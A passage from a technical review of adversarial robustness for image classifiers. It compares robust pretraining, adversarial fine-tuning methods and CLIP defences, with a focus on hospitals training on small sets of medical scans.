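| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8/255 | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
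| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

With ordinary pretraining, robust accuracy was at most 0.05% in every row, so robust pretraining did transfer some robustness, even without adversarial training on the new task's images. But adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave 53.11% robust accuracy at 5/255, more than twice the 22.66% from transferred features. On CIFAR-100 it gave 29.54%, almost twice the accuracy from transferred features.

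All of these tasks use everyday photographs. When Shafahi and colleagues tested the same network on CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 25.16% on the 50 classes it had learned in pretraining and 15.86% on the other 50. Robust accuracy was lower even when only the classes changed, and a change from photographs to X-rays is much larger.

Shafahi and colleagues used subsets of CIFAR-100 to compare fixed layers with adversarial training from scratch and with adversarial fine-tuning of a robust ImageNet network. With very few images per class, the fixed layers gave the best clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave better robust accuracy, but the fixed layers still had better clean accuracy. It is hard to say which result would apply to a hospital with 4,708 X-rays, because it has few images in total but, with two classes, more per class than the 500 in CIFAR-100.

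Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the single final layer with a deeper network on top of ordinary ImageNet features. Under PGD, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 seemed to grow with depth and reached 6.61% with five hidden layers, but an attack with a different loss function reduced it to zero. PGD had stalled because the network was overconfident, a failure that Croce and Hein also found in other defences. On robust features, the extra layers did no harm but did not raise clean accuracy.

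Keeping a robust network's features fixed can limit clean accuracy on the new task. Shafahi and colleagues instead updated all layers while penalising drift from the original features. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 72.05% to 81.90% but lowered robust accuracy from 17.70% to 15.42%.

### Better features, but no test under attack

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adversarial pretraining makes a network more useful on new tasks when nobody attacks it. The experiments measured only clean accuracy, so they don't show whether robustness transfers, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does.

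When only a new final layer was trained on fixed features, the best robust network was more accurate than the best ordinary one on all 12 standard tasks tested, which included recognising aircraft, birds, food and pets. On textures, flowers and pets, the difference was less than a quarter of a percentage point. The largest gains were on CIFAR-100, from 60.08% to 81.16%, and on CIFAR-10, from 81.29% to 95.50%. When all layers were updated instead, no gain exceeded about three points.

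This seems to contradict the previous table, where robust pretraining always lowered clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues tried several network designs and perturbation budgets and kept the best combination for each task, whereas Shafahi's team used one robust ImageNet network. Ordinary ImageNet features also gave 90.49% on CIFAR-10 in Shafahi's experiments but only 81.29% in Salman's, so some of the 14-point gain may come from Salman's weaker baseline.

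The choice of budget matters for medicine. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the best ℓ2 training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. To explain this, they describe a task in which a single pixel decides the class. A network that has learned to ignore changes of that size cannot tell the classes apart, however many examples it gets. CIFAR images are small, and enlarging them for an ImageNet network spreads each pixel over many, so the differences between classes become large. When the researchers shrank the images of all 12 tasks to the same low resolution and enlarged them again, the tasks behaved much more alike.

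Many medical signs are faint. If a lung shadow is only three grey levels darker than the tissue around it, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can erase it, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size has learned to ignore them. A network pretrained with a small perturbation budget should therefore work better on unaltered scans for a hospital looking for subtle findings, but it would be less robust.

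### Pretraining without labels

Most networks in use today learned from more than labelled photographs. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar features to two differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph. One might hope that such features are inherently more robust.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised networks and one trained with labels. All were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs without adversarial training. Each network got a new final layer for each of several everyday-image tasks. Under attack, the average accuracy of the network trained with labels fell from 74.6% to 31.2%. The best self-supervised network, MoCoV3, fell from 80.5% to 40.3%, and another, SwAV, fell from 79.2% to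 32.4%.

These averages combine attacks tailored to each image with a weaker attack that adds the same pattern to every image. They are not comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is usually near zero for ordinary networks. The advantage of self-supervised learning shrank considerably when Çağatan and colleagues updated all layers. All eight networks were about equally vulnerable when finding or outlining objects. Self-supervised pretraining adds at best a little robustness, and a hospital would still need adversarial training at some stage.

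### Robust models that need no training on scans

CLIP-type models can classify scans without any further training, even of the final layer. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on over 400 million images and captions from the web so that an image and its caption get similar features. To classify a scan, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of lymph node tissue containing tumour", and the model picks the class whose sentence features are closest in direction to the image's features. The sentence features serve as the weights $w_k$, so the bound on feature movement still applies. Because this zero-shot use involves no training on the hospital's scans, the model cannot reveal anything about the hospital's patients.

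Plain CLIP has almost no robustness. The usual repair is adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder on ImageNet, in the hope that the robustness will extend to tasks that the model has not seen. The first widely used method, TeCoA, attacks ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to match them with their correct class names anyway. A later one, FARE, uses no labels. As Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, describe it, FARE solves

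$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le r} \big\|\phi_\theta(x') - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\right],$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original CLIP encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the new one. This comes close to minimising $\kappa$ directly. If the distance inside the formula is never more than 0.25 for a given photograph, then the features of the altered and the unaltered photograph both lie within 0.25 of the same point, and $\kappa$ is at most 0.5. But the photographs come from ImageNet, and the guarantee covers only those.

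In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods with their own. Their method also attacks broader categories, such as "canine" or "carnivore" above "fox", and can combine several category trees. They fine-tuned every model on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and tested it on ImageNet and 14 other datasets, including PatchCamelyon, the two-class set of lymph-node images. They measured robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255.

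| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | PatchCamelyon, clean | PatchCamelyon, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no robust fine-tuning | 59.13% | 1.48% | 52.26% | 0.08% |
| FARE | 57.86% | 29.80% | 44.89% | 22.51% |
| PMG-FT | 60.20% | 38.94% | 48.47% | 26.10% |
| TeCoA | 58.69% | 41.48% | 47.23% | 26.81% |
| AoS | 60.58% | 47.27% | 50.22% | 36.19% |
| Category trees (Dong and colleagues) | 61.86% | 49.09% | 51.69% | 37.82% |

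On ImageNet, the best model classified 49.09% of the attacked photographs correctly, which is impressive for a task with 1,000 classes. The accuracies in the last column are not evidence that much of this robustness carried over to tissue images, because PatchCamelyon's two classes are about equally common and always giving the same answer would score about 50%, attacked or not. Every robustly fine-tuned model did worse than that under attack, and none was noticeably better even on unaltered images.

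With the category trees, 73% of the correct answers on tissue survived the attack, close to the 79% on ImageNet. But a model whose answers hardly depend on the image would also keep most of its correct answers. The models had no useful accuracy on tissue, so the experiment cannot show whether $\kappa$ stayed small there.

Averages over many datasets hide cases where robust accuracy rises without the model becoming useful. Dong and colleagues report that their best model has an average robust accuracy of 45.39% over all 15 datasets, compared with 7.21% for plain CLIP. About 2.5 points of that difference come from one such case, PatchCamelyon, where robust accuracy rose from 0.08% to 37.82%.

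*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports similar figures at 1/255. On PatchCamelyon, plain CLIP had a clean accuracy of 41.45% and a robust accuracy of 0.49%, while TeCoA had a clean accuracy of 43.80%. Reversing all of plain CLIP's answers would have given a clean accuracy of 58.55%, so the wording of the two sentences was biasing the model slightly toward wrong answers.

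Waseda and colleagues tested a larger budget, 4/255, with AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. On PatchCamelyon, FARE's clean and robust accuracy were both 48.0%. In a larger version of CLIP, FARE again scored 48.0% on both, and TeCoA scored 48.0% and 47.2%. The most likely explanation is that 48% of the sampled images belong to one class and these models put nearly all images in it, in which case their stable accuracy under attack doesn't show that the defences work.

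Including PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images, changed the ranking of methods. Among the larger models, FARE had the best average robust accuracy over 12 unseen datasets, 25.53%, ahead of 24.66% for the method that Waseda and colleagues propose. Without PatchCamelyon, FARE's average falls to 23.49% and theirs to 24.32%. Their model had the best clean accuracy on the tissue images, 60.7%, but its average robust accuracy was lower than FARE's because it distinguished between the classes to some extent. A hospital that chooses a model by average robustness could end up with one whose predictions don't depend on the scan. It should look at accuracy for each class, or at AUC.

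The budget of 1/255 is also smaller than the 4/255 used in most of the medical studies above. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned and tested at 4/255, their method's average accuracy over the 15 datasets fell to 38.75% on unaltered images and 14.71% under AutoAttack. Mouton and colleagues' small networks, trained adversarially on medical images alone, reached at least 57% at the same budget. The comparison is rough because their images were much smaller and their datasets different, but it gives a hospital little reason to prefer a zero-shot model to adversarial training on its own scans.

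### A CLIP model that learned from X-rays

CLIP trained on everyday images may do badly on tissue because web images contain little of it. Dong and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with a CLIP-type model trained on radiology images and their accompanying reports. They tested it zero-shot on three chest X-ray datasets (NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, and PadChest, which covers 192 diseases). The attacks used 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation size of 1/255 and also slightly perturbed the text input.

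| Test set | TeCoA: AUC without attack | TeCoA: AUC under attack | Category trees: AUC without attack | Category trees: AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.857 | 0.685 | 0.876 | 0.724 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.674 | 0.526 | 0.730 | 0.571 |
| PadChest | 0.602 | 0.483 | 0.639 | 0.562 |

The model with category trees kept about 60% of its margin over guessing on CheXpert and less than a third on ChestX-ray14. These results are modest for an attack budget of one grey level, but they are far more meaningful than the tissue results because the model could classify the X-rays without an attack.

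Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the radiology model on MIMIC, a large public collection of chest X-rays with their reports, rather than on ImageNet, and then tested it on other chest X-rays. The fine-tuning therefore relied on public data from the same field, which the hospitals this report is concerned with don't have. The paper did not report the model's results without robust fine-tuning, or with robust fine-tuning on photographs, so we can't tell how much robustness the MIMIC images added or whether photographs would have done nearly as well.

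### More varied photographs or sources closer to the scans?

Researchers who think ImageNet is too narrow a source disagree about what should replace it. Some want adversarial training on far more varied web images, while others look for source data that resemble the target data, which in medicine means other scans.

The best evidence for variety in training data comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*. They argue that brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to ImageNet. They instead trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned web images. Training ran in three stages with increasing image sizes. The first stage alone processed about 5 billion images, counting repeats, and the whole run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. A hospital could not afford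 to train such a model but could download it.

At 4/255, the new model had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for the best TeCoA model. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs sorted by make and model, it had 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for the best earlier model. Its clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary CLIP on most tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair because the new network was larger and took larger images as input, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain the 75-point gap on Stanford Cars.

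The gains vanished on EuroSAT, a ten-class satellite image dataset. The new model had a robust accuracy of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE and 6.5% for TeCoA, while guessing gives about 10%. Its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with about 62% for ordinary CLIP. The web has many pictures of cars but few satellite pictures labelled by land use. Medical scans are probably closer to the satellite pictures in this respect, so the car result is a poor guide for hospitals. Wang and colleagues did not test any medical images.

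Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea with less compute in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on one million image–caption pairs from the web, about as many images as ImageNet has. Their attack alters a whole batch of images at once so that they no longer match their captions, and training restores the match. They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets, and adding more web data kept improving them. They also added a penalty on how far an attack moves the features, which mainly protected clean accuracy, and a penalty on how far it moves the match scores, which improved robustness. This is consistent with the bound, in which only movement along the difference between two classes can change the answer.

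Waseda and colleagues kept the ImageNet photographs but replaced the class names with descriptions of about 50 words, which another model wrote for each photograph. At 4/255, average robust accuracy over 16 unseen datasets was 25.8%, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. Removing all nouns from the descriptions raised robust accuracy on a texture dataset from 14.6% to 20.8%, probably because the texture names are adjectives, but lowered the average over all 16 datasets.

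The case for closer sources rests on a different kind of test, which measures how much a network relies on a confounder, something that goes along with the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used this test to compare networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Both were fine-tuned to find lung masses or a partly collapsed lung, using small sets of 248 to 500 scans for training and validation. They had similar AUCs on ordinary test images.

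The researchers deliberately introduced the confounders, which were a small text tag like those hospitals add to X-rays, smoothing or noise too slight for a person to notice, and the patient's gender. The confounder appeared in some or all of the images with the disease during training but only in the healthy ones during testing, so a network that relied on it would get the answers backwards.

On CT scans with the tag, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02, and the RadImageNet network's fell to 0.22. With smoothing, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the RadImageNet network's fell only from 0.83 to 0.60. With gender, a more realistic confounder, the RadImageNet network was still ahead, by 0.12 on average. Networks that started from random parameters called nearly every X-ray healthy, which made them look immune. The same mistake made some CLIP models look robust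 on tissue.

Pretraining on medical images instead of everyday ones did not always help. On X-rays with added noise, the RadImageNet network relied on the noise about as much as the ImageNet one. Juodelyte and colleagues note that RadImageNet contains no X-rays, and that noise forms streaks in CT but affects each pixel separately in X-rays. So for the hospital with the children's X-rays, even public scans of other types may be too different to protect against some weaknesses.

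These results do not measure resistance to attack, because a confounder is the same in every image, while an attacker searches for the change that harms a particular model most. The networks' reliance on imperceptible smoothing does suggest that ImageNet features respond to invisible patterns, which attackers also exploit. But the RadImageNet networks had ordinary pretraining, and features from ordinary pretraining gave almost zero robust accuracy in every experiment where Shafahi and colleagues trained a new final layer. Networks would probably need adversarial pretraining on RadImageNet before their features could withstand an attack.

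Researchers who favour varied pretraining data have so far attacked their models mostly on everyday pictures, while those who favour sources closer to medical scans have tested on scans but without attacks. A fair comparison would adversarially pretrain one network design separately on ImageNet, web images and scans of other organs, then attack all three versions on the same X-rays with the pretrained layers fixed. A hospital can run a small version of this with whatever robust networks it can download. It would train a new final layer on each, measure how far an attack moves the features of its own scans, and compare that movement with the gaps between the class scores.

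## How should a pretrained model be fine-tuned on a small private dataset?

A hospital that trains only a new final layer on robust features gets some robustness, but adversarial training on the new task gave about twice as much in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments. The hospital can instead continue training the network on adversarially perturbed versions of its own scans. It then has to choose whether to start from a robust or an ordinary model, which layers to update, which training loss to use, and how strong the attacks should be at each stage of training.

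### Robust or ordinary starting weights

Until recently, most researchers assumed that the starting model had to be robust. Ngnawé and colleagues describe three methods that depend on this:

- TWINS runs two networks that share their parameters. One keeps the image statistics from pretraining, and the other collects new ones from the new task. Its developers called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness".
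- AutoLoRA handles the loss on unaltered images with small added matrices and reserves the robust network for the loss on attacked images, because the two losses can pull the same parameters in opposite directions. It did worst when it started from an ordinary model.
- RoLi trains a new final layer on attacked images first and then updates all layers. With an ordinary network the first step fails badly, probably because no final layer can be robust if an attacker can move the features almost at will.

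All three methods try to preserve robustness that the network already has, so their poor results on networks with none are unsurprising. These results do not prove that an ordinary network cannot become robust during fine-tuning.

Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, compared 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, five of photographs and one of satellite images. They trained either the final layer for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), all layers for 5, or all layers for 50. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, on images with blur and similar corruptions, and under AutoAttack with three distance measures.

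When fine-tuning updated only the final layer or ran for only 5 epochs, the top three configurations all started from robust networks. When it updated all layers for 50 epochs, the best configuration that started from a robust network ranked ninth out of 80. The top one was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with ordinary pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. Robust pretraining therefore seems to help most when the hospital can train only briefly or only a few parameters. But the ranking combines five kinds of test, and only one of them matches the attack used in training, so robust pretraining could still be ahead on that test.

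### Which layers to update

Updating all layers for 50 epochs worked best in this study. The best such configuration averaged about 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests, compared with about 43% for the best one that trained only the final layer. Final-layer training was still a useful, low-compute way to predict which network designs would do well after full training. It would be a poor way to choose between robust and ordinary pretraining, because it favours robust networks much more than full training does.

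LoRA lies between these two extremes. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, so the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. If $W$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights, while $A$ and $B$ with an inner width of 32 have 49,152 in total. This saves memory, but LoRA has tended to give less robustness than full adversarial training.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, suggest training a small part of the original weights instead. They run one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights that receive the largest gradients, then train only the top 5% and freeze the rest. In a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained on CIFAR-10, these weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting them to zero in the finished model cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing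 a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network needs these weights for clean inputs too.

At a budget of 8/255, this method beat LoRA by about three percentage points in clean and robust accuracy. On that network, it also beat full adversarial training under all four attacks. It does not save computing time, since every attack still needs the gradient of the whole network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of familiar objects, so the result may not hold for 2,000 scans.

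A hospital could also leave the pretrained model unchanged and put a robust component in front of it. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on unlabeled images from the new task. It learns to rebuild each image and to give an image and its attacked version similar codes. The pretrained model then receives the rebuilt image, and only a new final layer is trained with labels. The researchers developed this method because adversarial training is slow. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes about one hour without attacks and more than 20 hours with them.

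The proven limit on how much an attack can raise the loss depends on how similar the two codes are and on how steeply the classifier's output can change when the code changes. The classifier includes an ordinary pretrained network, whose output can change very steeply, so the limit may be too loose to guarantee much. A hospital that tries this should test the defense by attacking the autoencoder and the classifier together, because a real white-box attacker would.

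### Which training loss

Classic adversarial training uses only the loss on attacked images, whereas TRADES, which Mouton and colleagues used, also rewards correct answers on unaltered images. Heuillet and colleagues found TRADES better overall, especially for big networks and convolutional ones, but the two losses did about equally well for pure transformers. TRADES needs more memory because it processes both versions of each image.

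They also recommend fine-tuning a robust network with a different loss from the one used to pretrain it, because the best configuration on five of the six datasets did this. But all their robust networks were pretrained with classic adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES. The result may show only that TRADES works better.

### Letting the model learn the task before attacking it

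Ngnawé and colleagues challenged the view that robust pretraining is necessary. They used classic adversarial training to fine-tune all layers of six networks that had not been robustly pretrained, for 50 epochs on each of five photo datasets covering aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and everyday objects (Caltech-256). With the perturbation budget fixed at 4/255, a Swin model (a transformer that processes an image in small windows) reached 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy on Aircraft, which has 100 classes. When the budget rose from zero to 4/255 during training, the same model reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy.

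The fixed budget failed because it delayed learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. Under attacks at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. Ngnawé and colleagues think that strong attacks early in training distort the features the network needs for the new task, so that it has too few epochs left when it starts to learn.

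Their remedy is a schedule for the budget. If $r$ is the final budget, the budget in epoch $t$ is

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 12 \\ r\,\dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12 \le t < 37 \\ r & t \ge 37. \end{cases}$$

With $r = 4/255$, the network first trains for 12 epochs without attacks. The attacker may then change each pixel by up to 1.6 grey levels in epoch 22, 3.2 in epoch 32, and 4 from epoch 37 onward.

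The researchers chose 12 and 37 by looking at the Swin model on Aircraft and at the average delay, so the most striking example also helped to set the schedule. The schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, at both 4/255 and 8/255. It improved robust accuracy in 21 of the 30 at 4/255 and in 28 at 8/255. Most of these tests used ten steps of an improved PGD. Switching to AutoAttack lowered the Swin model's measured robust accuracy on Aircraft only slightly, from 32.0% to 31.4%.

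Raising the attack budget gradually is essential. On Cars, a Swin model that trained without attacks for 12 epochs and then at the full 4/255 budget fell to 1.9% clean accuracy and never recovered. The exact epochs of the increase matter less. Raising the budget between epochs 5 and 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% for the standard schedule. A hospital that cares most about robustness to attacks could shorten the attack-free phase. An automatic version, which starts raising the budget once accuracy on held-out images stops improving, gave 84.2% clean and 38.4% robust accuracy.

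Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, found something similar when training CLIP with LoRA on a few labelled images per class. On photographs of pets, attacks of fixed strength lowered clean accuracy from 81.0% to 4.8%. When the attacks started weak and grew stronger, the model reached 82.0% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy. Umrajkar kept the budget constant and varied how thoroughly the attack searched within it, using the quantity

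$$c(x') = r\,\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\, \nabla_x L(x')\rangle .$$

The value $c$ estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack continued. Early in training the attack may stop while $c$ is still large, but later it has to bring $c$ close to zero. These tests used only a standard PGD attack, so the robust accuracies may be too high.

Adversarial training with a fixed attack budget can work on ordinary networks, which performed best when Heuillet and colleagues used a budget of 4/255. Their use of TRADES may explain this, since it rewards correct answers on unaltered images from the start and so lets the network learn the task while under attack. Ngnawé and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Heuillet's, tested the rising budget only with classic adversarial training.

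### How much a robust start still adds

Ngnawé and colleagues also ran both versions of training on robust starting models. These are the results on Aircraft at 4/255:

| Starting model | Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, ordinary | fixed | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Swin, ordinary | rising | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Swin, robust | fixed | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Swin, robust | rising | 77.2% | 49.9% |
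| ConvNeXt, ordinary | fixed | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | rising | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt, robust | fixed | 78.3% | 62.0% |
| ConvNeXt, robust | rising | 80.2% | 49.7% |

A ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining and a rising budget matched the clean accuracy of a robustly pretrained one with a fixed budget, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. Robust pretraining is therefore not essential, but it is very valuable if a suitable model is available. The rising budget suits ordinary networks best. On robustly pretrained ones, it raised clean accuracy by a few points but lowered robust accuracy by several.

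Robust accuracy can also fall slightly when an ordinary network trains with a rising budget. On Dogs, the Swin model's robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%, while its clean accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7%. To compare such models, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to $r$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,r]} = \frac{1}{r}\int_0^r \mathrm{Acc}_u \, du ,$$

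where $\mathrm{Acc}_u$ is the accuracy under attack with budget $u$. In practice, they measure accuracy at whole grey levels and average between neighbouring values. A model with accuracies of 80%, 74%, 66%, 58% and 50% at budgets of 0 to 4 grey levels has an expected robustness of 65.75%. On Dogs, the rising budget raised this figure from 44.2% to 48.5%.

Expected robustness is a reasonable summary, but it treats every budget up to $r$ as equally likely, and someone who wants to fool an insurer's model has no reason to stop at one grey level if four are safe. A hospital could instead estimate the share of scans that are attacked at full strength. On Dogs, the schedule gains 10.8 points over the fixed budget on unaltered images and loses 2.6 on attacked ones, so its overall accuracy is higher unless more than about 80% of the images are attacked. For the robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft, the schedule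 gains 1.9 points and loses 12.3, so the fixed budget is better once more than about 13% are attacked.

Protecting clean accuracy can weaken a model against attacks larger than those it was trained on. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares plain adversarial fine-tuning with a gentler variant for networks that recognise places in photographs. When the networks could lose at most five points of clean accuracy, plain adversarial fine-tuning gave no robustness. Without that limit, it lost about ten points more clean accuracy than the variant. But when attacks had twice the perturbation budget used in training, the plain method kept between 0.4% and 31.0% accuracy, depending on the test, while the variant kept only between 0.0% and 6.4%. A hospital should therefore also test its model against attacks somewhat larger than those used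 in training.

### Robustness rises and then falls in ordinary fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing a good fine-tuning method and stopping early can give a model some robustness without adversarial training. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods, starting from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet photographs, and attacked the models repeatedly during training with PGD attacks of size 1/255.

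On Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the network first adapts its pretrained features to the new task, which improves both accuracies, and later learns fragile patterns that improve only clean accuracy.

Each method's score is the area under a curve of robust against clean accuracy, drawn through the points from throughout training that no other point beat on both. A larger area is better.

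| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | only the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | small added modules with compressed weights | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | factors that rescale the network's internal signals | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | narrow added matrices in the attention layers | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
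| Adapter | small added modules between layers | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Final layer only | the new final layer | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit did best on the easy task and Compacter on the harder ones, though only narrowly. Li and colleagues conclude that methods that change the attention layers, where a transformer relates image patches to each other, give the best balance on hard tasks. Their figures only partly support this, since LoRA and Adapter also work in or near those layers and came last on Caltech-256.

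All these areas are small. A peak of 25% at one grey level is far below what adversarial training achieves at four, so early stopping is no substitute for it. Robustness to a change of image style levelled off instead of falling, and full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on new styles, about 73%, compared with 61% for training only the final layer. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports an early peak and later loss for image corruptions too, so the levelling off that Li and colleagues found may not hold for every kind of change.

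### Tests on medical images

The experiments above all used photographs or satellite images. The most direct evidence that adversarial fine-tuning also works on medical scans comes from *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which tested vision-language models on eight kinds of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound. These models take both images and text. Under PGD, accuracy fell to about 25% with ordinary fine-tuning, and was about 58 percentage points higher with adversarial fine-tuning.

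The gain from retraining on attacked images can depend heavily on the type of medical image. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* describes attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image. After five rounds of retraining, the share of retinal scans that the pattern fooled fell from 70.2% to 13.1%. For chest X-rays it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the model put most attacked X-rays in the "normal" class, so the drop overstates the improvement. Retraining hardly helped on skin lesions. An attacker may not need medical images to make such a pattern. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that everyday images are enough when the medical model started from a network pretrained on photographs.

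Chen and Luo (2024), in *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, try to make scans look more like the photographs used to pretrain the network. They put two small modules in front of the network and train them together with the classifier. The first adapts the scan's texture, and the second turns the grey image into a colour one. To discourage the modules from destroying diagnostic detail, a penalty compares 40 texture features of the scan before and after colouring. These features summarise how often pairs of grey levels occur three pixels apart in various directions.

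Chen and Luo tested this on brain MRI, chest CT, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound, and reported that attacks became less effective while accuracy stayed competitive. Their method includes no adversarial training, and they tested it with four standard gradient attacks (PGD and three relatives), none designed to target the added modules. Croce and Hein showed that such defences often look strong only because the gradient attack stalls. A hospital should not rely on the method until someone has tested it with AutoAttack and with an attack that targets the modules themselves.

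Martínez-Martínez and colleagues take a safer route by combining adversarial training with altered copies of each scan. For a scan $x$, an attacked version $x'$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ with random changes such as higher contrast, their loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde{x}),\, f(x')\big).$$

The first term of the loss trains the model to give the correct answer on the attacked scan. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their average, and minimizing it trains the model to give similar predictions for all three versions of the scan. An earlier method used the unaltered scan in the first term, which made the model somewhat less robust.

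They tested the loss on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 ultrasound frames, attacking every model with 20 steps of PGD. The defence is in the weights, so a white-box attack already targets it. This makes the test more convincing than Chen and Luo's, though it is still weaker than AutoAttack. For the X-rays and ultrasound frames, they limited the perturbation to the size at which an ordinary model's accuracy began to fall, and a real attacker may be able to use much larger ones. The ultrasound frames came from only 195 videos, so frames of the same patient could make the test too easy unless the researchers kept each video entirely in either the training or the test set.

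The study's description of its networks mentions no pretrained weights, so a hospital cannot use its results to choose a starting model. No one seems to have published an experiment that adversarially pretrains a network on ImageNet, fine-tunes it on scans and then attacks it, so the most promising combination for photographs remains untested on medical images.

### A recipe for 2,000 labelled scans

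Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled chest X-rays, a public network pretrained on photographs and one good graphics card. The steps below assume the hospital trains without differential privacy, which would change several of them. Each step ends with the kind of evidence that supports it.

1. Split the scans by patient into 1,400 for training, 200 for validation and 400 for the final test. If the true robust accuracy is 60%, a test on 400 scans can easily be off by five points, so small differences between models mean little. (Scans: X-rays of the same patient are recognisably alike.)
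2. Choose the perturbation budget by showing radiologists altered and unaltered scans. Start with 2/255, because changes of about 2.5/255 were already visible on X-rays. (Scans, though only from an informal comparison.)
3. Download a robust and an ordinary network of the same design, such as ConvNeXt, and plan to fine-tune all layers of both. (Photographs only for the robust network. For ordinary pretraining, there is evidence from scans that it improves clean accuracy.)
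4. Train the robust network for 50 epochs with TRADES and a fixed budget. Train the ordinary one with classic adversarial training and the rising budget, reaching full strength at epoch 37. With 32 scans per step, 50 epochs are 2,200 steps. Ten attack steps each make this about 24,000 passes through the network, which should take hours and not weeks. (Photographs only.)
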